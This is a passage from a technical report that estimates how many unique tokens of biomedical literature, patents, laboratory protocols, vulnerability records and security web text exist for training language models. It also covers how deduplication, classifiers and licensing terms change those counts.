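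Derived datasets are a more avoidable source of double counting. BIOMEDICA, an image collection described in *Beyond Captions* (2026), includes more than six million full articles from the open access subset. Touchent and colleagues labelled the paragraphs of 4.5 million articles from the same subset, and the Common Pile includes 3.8 million. Adding these counts gives over 14 million articles, but the subset contains only about seven million. Similarly, Chang and colleagues released 23.3 million abstracts divided into sections such as methods and results. The model that divided them was instructed to copy the text word for word, so they add no new text to PubMed.

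Some biological corpora hardly overlap with this literature because they aren't made of articles. *TheBioCollection* (2026) has 52.6 billion tokens, nearly as many as the middle estimate for the open access subset, but its compilers built it from databases of molecules, proteins, genomic sequences, cells and biological pathways. Training on it more than doubled a model's score on a test suite that the same team designed to match the corpus. It may be valuable, but it belongs in a separate count from the written literature.

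### Why earlier corpora differ

Published biomedical training runs suggest very different amounts of available text. According to Touchent and colleagues, BioMistral used 3 billion tokens, Meditron 46 billion and PMC-LLaMA 75 billion, although all three drew on PubMed Central. BioMedLM's corpus has 34.6 billion tokens.

Labrak and colleagues chose BioMistral's figure to fit their computing time, so it is almost no guide to the supply. The remaining figures differ partly because they date from different years. PubMed Central's *Text Mining Collections* put the open access subset at more than 2.75 million articles in December 2020, which at 9,600 tokens each is 26 billion tokens. The 4.5 million articles that Touchent and colleagues used would make 43 billion at that length, and the January 2026 edition makes 68 billion.

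BioMedLM's corpus is a decent check on this method because it came from the Pile, whose compilers gathered their text around the end of 2020. The method estimates 9,700 tokens for each of 2.75 million articles and 290 tokens for each of the roughly 19 million abstracts whose articles were not in the subset. The total is 32 billion tokens, about 7% below the actual 34.6 billion. Both mean lengths come from the Pile, so this really checks only the document counts.

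Meditron's 46 billion tokens include PubMed abstracts, clinical guidelines and some general text for replay, so the biomedical part is smaller than the total. PMC-LLaMA's 75 billion tokens are harder to reconcile with the size of the subset. At 9,600 tokens an article, they would take 7.8 million articles, more than Holzwarth and colleagues found there two years after the model's paper appeared. The developers also used medical textbooks, which may account for part of the difference, and repeated passes or a conversion that yields more tokens per article could account for the rest. The 75 billion figure is a count of training tokens, not unique tokens.

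Touchent and colleagues trained every version of their model on exactly 33.6 billion tokens, but the amount of unique text differed between versions. For one version they included each mainly clinical article ten times, and for another they removed paragraphs of low educational value. The training total alone therefore doesn't show how much unique text was used.

### Low, middle and high values

The estimate below starts from the open access subset and adds only what the subset lacks. Subtracting the subset's 7.1 million papers from the 28.7 million abstracts in PubMed leaves 21.6 million abstracts to add. This assumes every paper in the subset has an abstract in PubMed, which is nearly true. The low value for preprints leaves out all those later published, assuming each duplicates an article already counted. The high value keeps them all and includes arXiv's quantitative biology preprints.

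| Billions of unique tokens | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles in the open access subset | 45 | 64 | 85 |
| PubMed abstracts of other papers | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Preprints without a counted journal version | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Biomedical papers in peS2o but not in PubMed Central | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 52 | 78 | 109 |

Article length accounts for most of the spread, so running the base model's tokenizer over a few thousand randomly chosen articles would narrow it more than a better count of preprints or abstracts would. At the same mean length, the 4.7 million articles elsewhere in PubMed Central would add at most 45 billion tokens. This would bring the middle total to about 122 billion after subtracting their abstracts from the second row.

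## Patents and laboratory protocols

US patents hold about 165 billion tokens, roughly twice the middle estimate for biomedical articles, though most of that text is unrelated to biology. The main collections of laboratory protocols, which give step-by-step instructions for experiments, together probably hold about half a billion tokens. But a model can learn much more from protocols than from the same amount of patent text, and this difference is almost as large as the difference in size, so size is a poor guide to which source matters more.

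### How much patent text there is

Kandpal and colleagues started from 20.3 million US patents and published applications, the oldest from 1782. After filtering, they had 17.0 million documents containing 661.1 GB of text.

- 661.1 billion bytes / 4 = 165 billion tokens
- 165 billion tokens / 17.0 million documents = 9,700 tokens a document

The total would be 140 billion tokens at 4.73 bytes per token, the rate Gao and colleagues measured for the background sections of patents. Chemical names and tables raise the count, which would be 205 billion at the rate for full biomedical articles.

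Most of these documents are about machines, electronics, software and similar subjects. Kandpal and colleagues don't divide them by subject, but patent offices give every patent classification codes, so anyone with the metadata could count the life-science and chemistry patents directly. Without that count, the estimate below uses guessed shares of 10% for a narrow definition (medicines and biotechnology), 20% if chemistry is included and 30% if medical devices are also included.

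Filtering may have lowered that share. It removed 16% of the documents but 34% of the text, so the discarded documents averaged about 105,000 bytes, nearly three times the length of those kept. One filter, meant to catch scanning errors, drops documents whose words are improbable in ordinary English, so it could also drop long patents full of chemical names or genetic sequences.

Repetition is a bigger problem for patents than for articles. The US patent office has published most applications since 2001, usually before deciding on them. Applicants can't add new matter to the description after filing, so a granted patent largely repeats its application, with revised claims. An applicant can also file a continuation, which reuses an earlier description to claim something else. These related patents form a family, and including European or international filings would add more copies.

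Kandpal and colleagues' deduplication probably missed many patents and applications that share a description. It counts a document as a duplicate only if at least 90% of its 20-word sequences are repeated, so it misses a copy in which one word in every 190 is changed, evenly spread, or one in which the claims make up a tenth of the text and are completely rewritten. If two fifths of the documents are applications and two thirds of those became patents, 27% of the collection would repeat a description found elsewhere in it, but filtering and deduplication together removed only 16%. Continuations add to the repetition, so the middle estimate subtracts a third.

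| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US patents, tokens | 140 billion | 165 billion | 205 billion |
| Share in life sciences and chemistry | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share left after removing repeats | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Unique tokens in these fields | 7 billion | 22 billion | 49 billion |

The high value is seven times the low one, mostly because of the difference in subject share. Even the middle value would add more than a quarter to the 78 billion tokens estimated for abstracts, articles and preprints.

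### What patents contain and leave out

A US patent has a background section, a detailed description and a set of claims. The background explains a technical problem and earlier attempts to solve it. The Pile included only the background sections of granted patents. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) expected these sections to help researchers build models for problem-solving. The claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. Each claim is a single, often very long sentence, and many repeat an earlier claim with one added condition.

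A patent's description is the most informative part for a biologist or chemist. It often includes worked examples, sometimes for compounds that no journal article covers. But because it is written to secure a broad right, it also tends to list every ingredient or condition the applicant might want to protect, including many that nobody has tried. US practice also allows "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments that nobody has performed. By convention these are written in the present tense, and in plain text the tense may be the only sign that they are not real results.

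Patent law requires enough detail for a skilled reader to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Applicants can therefore leave out what such a reader already knows, and they have little reason to report failed attempts or how often a procedure works. A text corpus also lacks the drawings, which the description refers to constantly.

### A quality test for each source

To decide how much of each source to use, Kandpal and colleagues first trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of the larger sources, for 28 billion tokens. They found that the amount of text in a source was "poorly correlated" with its quality, as measured by the models' scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense. They then gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. Patents made up 36% of the filtered text but only 4% of the training tokens, because the final mixture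 included a quarter of the patent text, or 41.3 billion tokens. The last phase of training used only text the team considered high quality, and it included no patents.

The test covered only sources large enough to supply 28 billion tokens in fewer than four passes. Such a source needs at least seven billion tokens, or about 28 GB, and only 13 of the 30 sources are that large by their published sizes. The team assumed the smaller sources were good and repeated most of them six times. So the experiment shows that a large source can be poor, but provides no evidence that small ones are better.

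The low weight that patents received here is also a poor guide to their value for a specialist model. PubMed Central got only one pass in the main mixture and was also absent from the last phase, yet few would conclude that it has little value for medicine. In any case, a model this small can barely show expert knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, a model of the same size trained for 28 billion tokens on the final mixture scored 29.5%, where guessing would give 25%. A group that wants a chemistry model would learn more from training on chemistry patents and testing on chemistry than from this weighting.

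### How much protocol text there is

Protocols are written quite differently from patents. *An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (2018) describes them as sequences of steps, mostly commands, with some statements of expected results and warnings about materials.

The best-known public site, protocols.io, has grown quickly. *BioPlanner* (2023) counted over 9,000 public protocols there, and *ProtoMed-LLM* (2024) collected about 15,000 in May 2024. A press release from the site's owner, *Springer Nature helps streamline researcher workflows and boost open sharing* (2025), gives a count of more than 23,000. Springer Nature also publishes the largest collection, the commercial *SpringerProtocols*, which has over 75,000 articles. Bio-protocol's *Improve Research Reproducibility* lists more than 5,000 peer-reviewed protocols and 2,000 preprints. The best counts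 for the other main sources come from the 26,933 protocols that Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) gathered for *BioProBench*, a test of how well models understand laboratory procedures.

Good figures for protocol length are harder to find, so the table uses assumed lengths of 1,500 tokens for a user-posted protocol, 5,000 for a typical methods article and 10,000 for the longer articles in *Nature Protocols*.

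| Collection | Protocols | Assumed tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpringerProtocols | 75,000 | 5,000 | 375 million |
| JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments | 8,947 | 5,000 | 45 million |
| Bio-protocol, with preprints | 7,000 | 5,000 | 35 million |
| protocols.io | 23,000 | 1,500 | 35 million |
| Nature Protocols | 2,829 | 10,000 | 28 million |
| Protocol Exchange and one laboratory's site | 1,412 | 1,500 | 2 million |
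| Total | 118,000 | | 520 million |

The total doesn't depend much on these guesses. If every protocol were as long as a full biomedical article, at 9,600 tokens, all 118,000 would come to 1.1 billion tokens, less than 1% of the patent tokens. Nearly three quarters of the protocol estimate comes from SpringerProtocols, and the other sources hold about 145 million tokens.

Cleaning would probably reduce the total a good deal. *ProtoMed-LLM* found several copies and versions of the same protocol on protocols.io, as well as entries with no steps. For *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 protocols from sites including *Nature Protocols*, Bio-protocol and protocols.io, and kept about 12,000. If cleaning removed half of the whole supply, about 260 million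 tokens would remain.

Bio-protocol also lists more than six million "concise methods", which are extracts from published research articles. At an assumed 300 tokens each, they would total 1.8 billion tokens, more than three times as many as the dedicated protocols, but an estimate that includes those articles already counts most of this text.

### What a small corpus can do

Sun and colleagues used their 12,000 protocols to train Qwen3-8B to write new ones. The protocols probably totaled a few tens of millions of tokens. The model's average score on their own test rose from 34.3 to 52.1. The best of the much larger models of the time scored 48.4. Qwen3-8B also improved by an average of 10.9 points on three broader scientific tests.

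Little of this improvement came from continued pretraining. The team trained the model in three stages, first on the protocols as plain text, then on questions and tasks that another model had written from them, and finally with rewards for output that matched the real protocol's steps. Skipping the first stage lowered scores by only about 1.4 points on average. Most of the benefit came from using the protocols as a source of exercises and correct answers, which their token count doesn't measure. The scores measure similarity to a published protocol, and nobody carried out the experiments in a laboratory.

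Liu and colleagues got a similar result without further training, by letting existing models look up passages from their collection. Answers then included 62% of a protocol's necessary steps, up from 43%. The test questions came from the same collection, so this gain overstates the method's benefit. On 108 questions from an outside test, accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%.

### How much practical knowledge is in the text

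According to *An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols*, research groups around the world keep their own versions of protocols, which are adapted from a standard source and typically appear in the methods sections of articles. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) compares published protocols with the versions that scientists kept on Benchling, an electronic laboratory notebook, and turns the differences into 149 test tasks across nine areas of biology. These differences show that the procedure a laboratory follows can depart from the published text, and that the reasons may exist only in a private notebook or in someone's memory. They don't always show that the published protocol was incomplete, because some changes adapt a procedure to a new purpose.

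Journal articles usually describe methods in even less detail. Bio-protocol runs a service that lets readers ask an article's authors for the detailed protocol, which would be of little use if methods sections normally gave enough detail.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as what a healthy culture looks like or how firmly to handle a fragile sample. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. JoVE films experiments partly to capture it, and its articles make up a third of the collection that Liu and colleagues built. They acknowledge that their text-only version leaves out the images and video. Nobody has a good estimate of how much laboratory skill depends on tacit knowledge, and the proportion surely varies by technique. A model may infer some missing details from related text, but collecting more published protocols won't recover what nobody wrote down.

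### Molecules and sequences as text

Biological databases can supply far more tokens than protocols can, because software can turn almost any record into a string of characters. The standard notation SMILES represents a molecule's atoms and bonds as text, so ethanol becomes "CCO". A protein becomes a string with one letter for each amino acid, and DNA becomes a string of A, C, G and T. Software can also insert database fields into a sentence template to produce text such as "The molecular weight of ethanol is 46.07".

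The number of tokens depends heavily on the format. RCSB PDB, which runs the US branch of the worldwide archive of protein structures, reports 247,287 entries at the end of 2025. Suppose each entry is one protein of 300 amino acids.

- As a sequence, at two letters a token, it takes 150 tokens, and the archive 37 million.
- As a list of 2,400 atoms, with 80 characters of coordinates and labels for each, it takes 48,000 tokens, and the archive 12 billion.

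The second format has 320 times as many tokens for the same proteins. It adds their three-dimensional shapes, but most of the extra length is digits and repeated labels. Filling facts into fixed sentences can inflate the token count in a similar way, since a program can state one fact in ten ways.

Predicting the next amino acid may help a model learn patterns in proteins, but it gives the model no practice in following an argument or explaining a procedure. The usual rates for converting text to tokens don't apply either, because tokenizers built for prose break sequences into arbitrary fragments. Counting TheBioCollection's 52.6 billion tokens from structured databases as biomedical literature would raise the middle estimate by two thirds without adding any articles. Listing structured data separately, with the number of records and the format beside the token count, avoids that confusion.

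## Vulnerability records, exploit archives and security writing

Specialist computer security archives hold much less text than their record counts suggest. The public list of software vulnerabilities contains 50 to 130 million tokens, well below the half billion estimated for laboratory protocols. Advisories, exploit archives, competition write-ups and malware reports probably add a few hundred million more. Nearly all the remaining text is ordinary web text that a filter has labelled as security, and the amount depends heavily on the filter. One team's strictest setting kept 0.2 billion unique tokens from a web crawl, while another team's filter kept at least 20 billion from the same crawl.

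### Vulnerability records

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier. The US non-profit MITRE has run the list since 1999, when it had 321 entries (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*). The US standards agency, NIST, copies the records into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds details to some of them, such as a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products.

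Many records are a single sentence. One from June 2026, shown on NIST's *NVD Dashboard*, is about 18 tokens long: "Use after free in Windows Kernel allows an authorized attacker to elevate privileges locally." This means the core of Windows keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, and someone who already has an account can exploit this to gain more control. Other descriptions fill a paragraph.

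AppSec Santa's *software vulnerability statistics* puts the total at about 310,000 records in December 2025. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), taken from the official CVE files, add 109,348 between January and 5 December 2026, bringing the total to about 419,000. Two commercial sites have slightly higher totals, 424,017 in Strix's *CVE Vulnerability Database* and 432,182 in AKAOMA's *CVE Threat Dashboard*, perhaps because they include withdrawn records. The difference is at most about 3%, so it hardly affects the estimate.

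The number of tokens per record matters more. Three teams have turned vulnerability records into training text. Santillana (2026) built *VectraYX-Nano*, a small Spanish-language security model, though its NVD records are mostly in English. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) assembled *PRIMUS*, a set of security corpora, at Trend Micro. The third team, Suryanto and colleagues, trained the RedSage model.

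| Corpus | Records | Tokens | Tokens per record | 419,000 records at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectraYX-Nano | 87,998 | 11.4 million | 130 | 54 million |
| PRIMUS | 559,054 | 98.0 million | 175 | 73 million |
| RedSage | 194,134 | 60.2 million | 310 | 130 million |

The rates probably differ mostly because the teams kept different fields. A description alone is short, and lists of affected products can double the length of a record. There are more PRIMUS entries than records in the official CVE list, so they must include other databases or several entries for the same flaw.

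Newer records probably have less added text than older ones. AppSec Santa reports that only 28% of the records disclosed in 2025 received NVD's full set of details. In 2026 NIST decided to mark its backlog of records from before March as "Not Scheduled" and return to them only as resources allow. The highest rate, 310 tokens, is therefore probably too high for the whole list, and 175 is a reasonable middle value.

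The list is growing quickly. Epoch AI counts 4,275 new records in January 2026 and 17,223 in November, and about a quarter of all records date from 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. But at 175 tokens a record, November's records come to only three million tokens. At that pace, the list would need about 26 more years to reach a billion tokens.

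Adding other countries' databases would mostly count the same flaws again. Japan's official database held 265,431 vulnerabilities at the end of 2025, according to IPA's *Vulnerability Countermeasure Information Database JVN iPedia Registration Status*, but it collects or translates many of them from NVD. Santillana kept 50,601 Spanish translations of NVD records alongside the originals, which added 8.8 million tokens but no new vulnerabilities.

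### Advisories, exploits, write-ups and malware reports

An advisory is a notice from a software maker or a government agency that describes a flaw and explains how to fix it. Advisories often restate the CVE record, and several companies may publish one about the same flaw, so much of their text is repetition. If each CVE record had one advisory with 200 tokens of new text, advisories would add 84 million tokens. If each had two advisories with 300 new tokens apiece, they would add 251 million. Both cases are guesses, and the low estimate includes no tokens from advisories.

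An exploit is a program or a series of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The largest public archives hold tens of thousands of exploits. Santillana had 27,121 exploit entries totaling 3.3 million tokens. They averaged 122 tokens each, so few could include a complete program. A separate set of 2,385 translated entries averaged about 545 tokens. At those averages, an archive of 50,000 entries would hold between 6 and 27 million tokens. Including every program in full would raise the total considerably, but most of the added tokens would be source code.

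Competition write-ups are much longer. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and many publish write-ups explaining how they did it. Suryanto and colleagues collected 596 write-ups with 11.0 million tokens, or about 18,500 each, nearly twice the length of a biomedical article. All of them seem to come from one site, so write-ups from other sites may have a different average length. The team also collected tutorials and similar material on attack techniques, which brought the total for this kind of text to 38 million tokens.

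Nobody seems to have published a count of all write-ups. If 10,000 exist, they contain 185 million tokens at the length measured for RedSage. Half that length may be closer to typical, which would give 92 million. The tutorials and other material add 27 million to either total.

The number of entries in a collection of malware reports can be a poor guide to how much text it holds, because the entries are often summaries. PRIMUS includes 7,301 malware entries averaging 187 tokens and 11,317 reports averaging 83 tokens, all supplied by specialists at Trend Micro, for a total of 2.3 million tokens. A full report is probably about as long as the corpus's security blog posts and news articles, which average 3,310 tokens. At that length, the 11,317 reports would contain 37 million tokens, and three times as many would contain 112 million.

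The number of records can be a poor measure of the amount of text, as with malicious software packages, which attackers publish in the hope that programmers will install them. Mondoo's *state of vulnerabilities 2026* (2026) counts 192,742 of these packages in 2025, four times the number of new CVE records. But 142,256 of them date from November, when a self-spreading program was compromising code repositories. Records of near-identical packages from one outbreak probably repeat the same few sentences, so deduplication would remove most of them.

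### What hand-picked corpora contain

The curated part of PRIMUS has 191 million tokens. Vulnerability entries make up 51% of it, and security companies' websites, including product descriptions and technical documentation, make up another 34%. The remaining 15% is blogs, news, books, Wikipedia articles and the malware entries. Yu and colleagues had language models rewrite some badly formatted web pages as textbook passages, blog posts and questions with answers, so part of the set may be synthetic text.

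RedSage has two curated sets, one of 150 million tokens sorted into categories and one of 700 million tokens from other sites that Suryanto and colleagues trusted. Grouping the combined text by subject shows how much of it is about security.

| RedSage's curated text | Million tokens |
|---|---|
| General computing tutorials | 319 |
| Technical standards for the internet | 203 |
| Command-line cheat sheets and manuals | 79 |
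| Text reused from PRIMUS | 68 |
| Vulnerability records | 60 |
| Write-ups and tutorials on attack techniques | 38 |
| US government security publications | 30 |
| Security news | 20 |
| Wikipedia articles and study guides | 16 |
| Catalogues of weaknesses and attack methods | 11 |
| Documentation for security tools | 6 |
| Total | 850 |

The first three rows, which hold 601 million tokens (71% of the total), are mostly general computing text. Including this text makes sense for training, because security specialists need to know how networks and operating systems work, but a count of security text should leave most of it out. Without those rows and the text reused from PRIMUS, RedSage's curated sets contribute about 181 million tokens.

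The entry for cheat sheets also looks too large. Its 5,335 pages average 11,216 tokens, more than a full biomedical article, even though the project they come from aims to keep its pages brief. A fault in converting the pages may have added unrelated or repeated text. The cheat sheets supply 60 million tokens, 40% of the categorized set, so any error could be substantial.

The same documents can yield different token counts depending on how they are processed. PRIMUS and RedSage both list 6,636 Wikipedia articles on security, so they presumably use the same selection. The articles come to 9.6 million tokens in PRIMUS and 15.3 million in RedSage, about 60% more. The difference probably comes from how much markup each team kept and which tokenizer it used.

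Both projects tried to gather the best public sources of security text. Their curated collections total roughly 290 million tokens after removal of the obvious overlaps (Wikipedia articles, vulnerability records and MITRE's catalogues).

### How a classifier sets the size of the field

To collect billions of tokens, teams turn to the open web. They usually start from the FineWeb corpus, which has more than 15 trillion tokens, and train a small classifier model to recognise pages about security. The classifier scores each page from 0 to 1, and the team keeps pages above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold keeps more security text but also more pages on other topics.

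Yu and colleagues used their curated text as examples of security writing and ten times as many random FineWeb pages as examples of everything else. To choose a threshold, they sampled 50 pages from each range of scores and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each was about security. GPT-4o judged more than 60% of pages relevant at the higher scores but fewer than half below 0.003, so they set the threshold at 0.003. They also reported what a much stricter threshold would have kept.

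| Minimum score | Tokens before deduplication | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.21 billion | 0.23 billion |
| 0.003 | 15.3 billion | 2.57 billion |

The choice of threshold changes the final size by a factor of 11. Deduplication then removes more than four fifths of the text at either setting. FineWeb removed duplicates within each web snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times. Yu and colleagues trained one model on the 0.23 billion deduplicated tokens and another on an equally large sample containing duplicates, and the first did better on security tests. The deduplicated count is therefore more useful, though even the 2.57 billion tokens include many pages that are not about security.

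Simple keyword filters have the same problem. Santillana found 947 articles in the security categories of Spanish Wikipedia. A 65-keyword filter applied to a copy of the same encyclopedia accepted 53,590, nearly 57 times as many. Those articles supplied 82 million tokens, almost half of the training corpus. An article on the history of computing or a wartime cipher machine could easily contain one of the keywords, so how many of these articles count as security text depends on the purpose of the count.

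Some filters wrongly discard security text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* why they didn't use FineWeb to build the corpus for Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's security model. FineWeb's compilers discarded pages that a language detector didn't confidently identify as English. Security writing is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so this test can reject real security text, including CVE descriptions, and any count based on FineWeb misses that material.

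Kassianik and colleagues instead ran their own crawler and collected over 4 tebibytes of raw files. Extracting the text and filtering it for quality and relevance left just under 25 gibibytes, or 0.6% of the raw data. The final corpus has 5.1 billion tokens. That would be about 5.3 bytes per token, which is high for such technical text, so the 25 gibibytes may be the size before deduplication. The team also deliberately repeated some documents on attackers' methods, so the corpus has fewer than 5.1 billion unique tokens.

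*SecureBERT 2.0* (Aghaei, Jain and colleagues, 2025), from another Cisco team, reports the largest total, 13.6 billion text tokens. Filtered web pages supply 12.2 billion of them, or 90%. The first SecureBERT's corpus supplies 1.07 billion, and curated articles and reports supply 0.26 billion. The remaining 62 million come from security conversations, reasoning exercises and instructions. The model is for searching and classifying security documents, and it learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next token. The team trained it for 20 passes over the text, or about 272 billion tokens.

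### Separating the general text in RedSage

RedSage's web corpus is the best documented of the large ones. Suryanto and colleagues combined 89.8 billion tokens that their classifier had labelled as security text with about 26.9 billion from general educational pages, used as replay. Deduplication reduced the total from 116.7 billion tokens to 46.8 billion, which still includes both security text and replay.

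The reported 47.9% reduction in tokens from deduplication compares the final corpus with the 89.8 billion security tokens alone. Deduplication removed 60% of the tokens in the whole mixture.

The totals don't show directly how much of the 46.8 billion is security text, but they do limit the possibilities.

- If every general token survived, 46.8 − 26.9 = 19.9 billion tokens of security text remain. This is a firm minimum.
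- The team drew the general text in 20 separate random samples from the same 100 billion tokens, so some pages came up more than once. About 23.8 billion of the 26.9 billion tokens would be different from each other. If those all survived, 23 billion tokens of security text remain.
- If deduplication removed 60% of both kinds of text, 36 billion tokens of security text remain.

The answer is probably closer to 23 billion than to 36 billion. The security pool contained every copy of a page that the classifier had accepted, across 104 snapshots of the web. The general text was a small sample of a much larger collection, so it was less likely to include two copies of the same page, and deduplication would have removed less of it.

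Roughly the same proportions should hold for the 11.7 billion tokens that the team trained on. Security text would make up 6 to 9 billion of them, again probably nearer 6 billion, and general text would make up the other 3 to 6 billion.

These figures count everything the classifier accepted, including its mistakes. On a test set, 93.8% of the documents it labelled as security were about security. That result doesn't carry over to the web, where security pages are much rarer. The classifier searched about 24.5 billion pages and accepted 125 million, or one in 196. If it wrongly accepted one in every 400 unrelated pages, about 61 million of the 125 million, or nearly half, would be mistakes.

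The classifier's other test scores imply that it wrongly accepted about one in 80 unrelated documents. At that rate it would have accepted some 300 million unrelated web pages, far more than it accepted in total, so its error rate on the web must have been lower, though how much lower is unknown. A person could find out by reading a few hundred randomly chosen pages from the corpus, which would improve the estimate more than another large crawl.

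RedSage's classifier may also accept loosely related pages because of how it was trained. Its examples came from Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and the research archive arXiv, and were labelled by forum category, tag and keyword. Someone asking why a password won't work may post in a security forum, and a classifier trained on such posts would accept similar pages elsewhere. PRIMUS trained its classifier on vulnerability entries and the websites of security companies, which cover the subject more narrowly. This may be one reason why the PRIMUS filter found 15.3 billion tokens in FineWeb before deduplication and RedSage's found almost six times as many.

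The published sizes of the four projects therefore describe quite different things.

| Corpus | Published size | What the size includes besides unique security text |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMUS | 0.19 billion curated, 2.57 billion from the web | Unrelated pages near the threshold |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | Deliberate copies of some documents |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 13.6 billion | Unrelated pages, and possible overlap with the first SecureBERT corpus |
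| RedSage | 11.7 billion from the web, 0.85 billion curated | 3 to 6 billion tokens of replay, and 0.6 billion on general computing |

The four add up to about 34 billion tokens, but that total is a poor estimate of how much distinct text they contain. PRIMUS and RedSage both filtered FineWeb, RedSage reused part of PRIMUS, and the separate crawls probably visited many of the same sites.

### Why source code is counted apart

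Including source code would make the supply of security text look almost unlimited, because public collections of code run to terabytes. At 310 million tokens per gigabyte, the rate for a recent tokenizer, one terabyte holds 310 billion tokens, more than twenty times the 13.6 billion reported for SecureBERT 2.0.

Most of that code has no particular connection with security, and there is no clear way to separate security code from the rest. Almost any program could contain a vulnerability, but code with labels showing where its flaws are and why they matter is far scarcer than ordinary code. Aghaei and colleagues report 53 million code tokens, of which only 2.1 million come from their collection of annotated vulnerable code. Most of the remaining tokens appear in conversations.

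Teams can also use software to generate as much code as they want. Compiling one program for different processors, or with different settings, produces different versions of its machine instructions, which can be written out in a readable form called assembly code. Yu and colleagues found that most earlier pretraining work in security used this kind of material. It may help a model analyse compiled programs, but, as with the structured data on molecules and proteins, teams can produce any amount of it without adding explanations.

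Some code in security prose is unavoidable, since write-ups quote commands and advisories may include a few lines of a program. These short passages belong in the text count, but complete programs and repositories need a separate count that gives their size in bytes and their programming languages.

### Low, middle and high values

The estimate below leaves out source code and replay. Its row for reference works and other curated writing includes company sites, news, books, Wikipedia articles, government publications, catalogues of weaknesses and tool documentation. The low value omits the company sites and news, which a web crawl would also contain. The high value adds the internet's technical standards.

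For web text, the low value is the size of the deduplicated PRIMUS corpus. The high value assumes that 36 billion tokens of RedSage's corpus are security text and that its classifier made no mistakes. The middle value uses the more likely figure of 23 billion tokens and assumes that about half are relevant. This is close to the 12.2 billion tokens of web text in SecureBERT 2.0's corpus, but that corpus also contains irrelevant pages, so the agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

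| Millions of unique tokens | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | 50 | 70 | 130 |
| Advisories | 0 | 80 | 250 |
| Exploit archives, without most code | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Competition write-ups and tutorials | 38 | 120 | 210 |
| Malware reports | 2 | 37 | 110 |
| Reference works and other curated writing | 60 | 155 | 360 |
| Filtered web text | 2,600 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Total, rounded | 2,800 | 12,500 | 37,000 |

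Research papers on security would add to these totals. An average paper in peS2o has an estimated 7,500 tokens, so every 100,000 papers would add 750 million tokens, more than the sum of the middle values for all the specialist rows.

The middle total for security is about a sixth of the 78 billion tokens estimated for biomedicine, but the biomedical estimate counts only abstracts, articles and preprints, while 96% of the security total is web pages. Without the web pages, the specialist security sources hold about half a billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the biomedical estimate. A group that wants billions of tokens of security text therefore has to rely on a classifier to pick out relevant web pages.

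## What can be obtained under licences, server rules and paywalls

Most of the web pages in the security estimate are free to read, but few are openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the web carries an open licence. Open licences are more common among biomedical papers because many research funders require open publication, though publishers still charge for much of the literature.

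Almost all the text counted so far falls under one of four access conditions. The openly licensed row includes public-domain text, such as US patents.

| Condition | What a group may do | Biomedical examples | Security examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed | Use, change and share it for any purpose | Articles under CC BY, patents | Vulnerability records |
| Free to read | Read it; copying depends on the law and the site's terms | Much of PubMed Central | Blogs, write-ups, news |
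| Paywalled | Whatever the contract allows | Subscription journals | Commercial threat reports |
| Private | Nothing without the holder's consent | Hospital records, laboratory notebooks | Incident records, network logs |

Paywalled articles are probably the largest of these stocks in biomedicine. PubMed has abstracts for 28.7 million publications, and PubMed Central holds 11.8 million articles, so about 17 million publications with abstracts have no full text there. At 6,700 to 9,600 tokens each, they would contain 113 to 162 billion tokens, well above the middle estimate of 78 billion for abstracts, open access articles and preprints. The paywalled total may be lower, since many of these papers are old and short, and some are free on the publisher's site.

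### PubMed Central's tiers and services

*PMC Copyright Notice* warns that many articles in PubMed Central (PMC) are under copyright even though anyone can read them. Some journals label articles "open access" but keep ordinary copyright on them. The articles available for bulk download and reuse are mainly those in the open access subset, which PMC divides into three tiers.

| Tier | Licences |
|---|---|
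| Open to commercial use | CC BY, alone or with SA or ND, and CC0 |
| Closed to commercial use | CC BY-NC, alone or with SA or ND |
| Other | A custom licence, or no machine-readable Creative Commons licence |

CC0 gives up all rights. In the other Creative Commons licences, BY requires credit to the author, SA requires shared adaptations to use the same licence, NC forbids commercial use, and ND forbids sharing altered versions. The commercial tier includes CC BY-ND, so it is slightly wider than "openly licensed". The openly licensed articles that Kandpal and colleagues collected in late 2024 contain about 37 billion tokens, against 64 billion for the whole subset in January 2026. These figures imply an open share of 58%, but the actual share is probably somewhat higher because the subset grew between those dates.

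Author manuscripts have their own default terms, which allow text mining and any other use that counts as fair use under US law.

PubMed Central permits automated retrieval only through its Cloud Service, the E-Utilities and BioC programming interfaces, and OAI-PMH, a standard protocol for harvesting archives. It prohibits bulk downloading from the ordinary website. According to MSK Library, which serves a New York cancer centre, the archive's systems detect such downloads and block the range of IP addresses they come from, so one researcher's downloads could also cut off colleagues.

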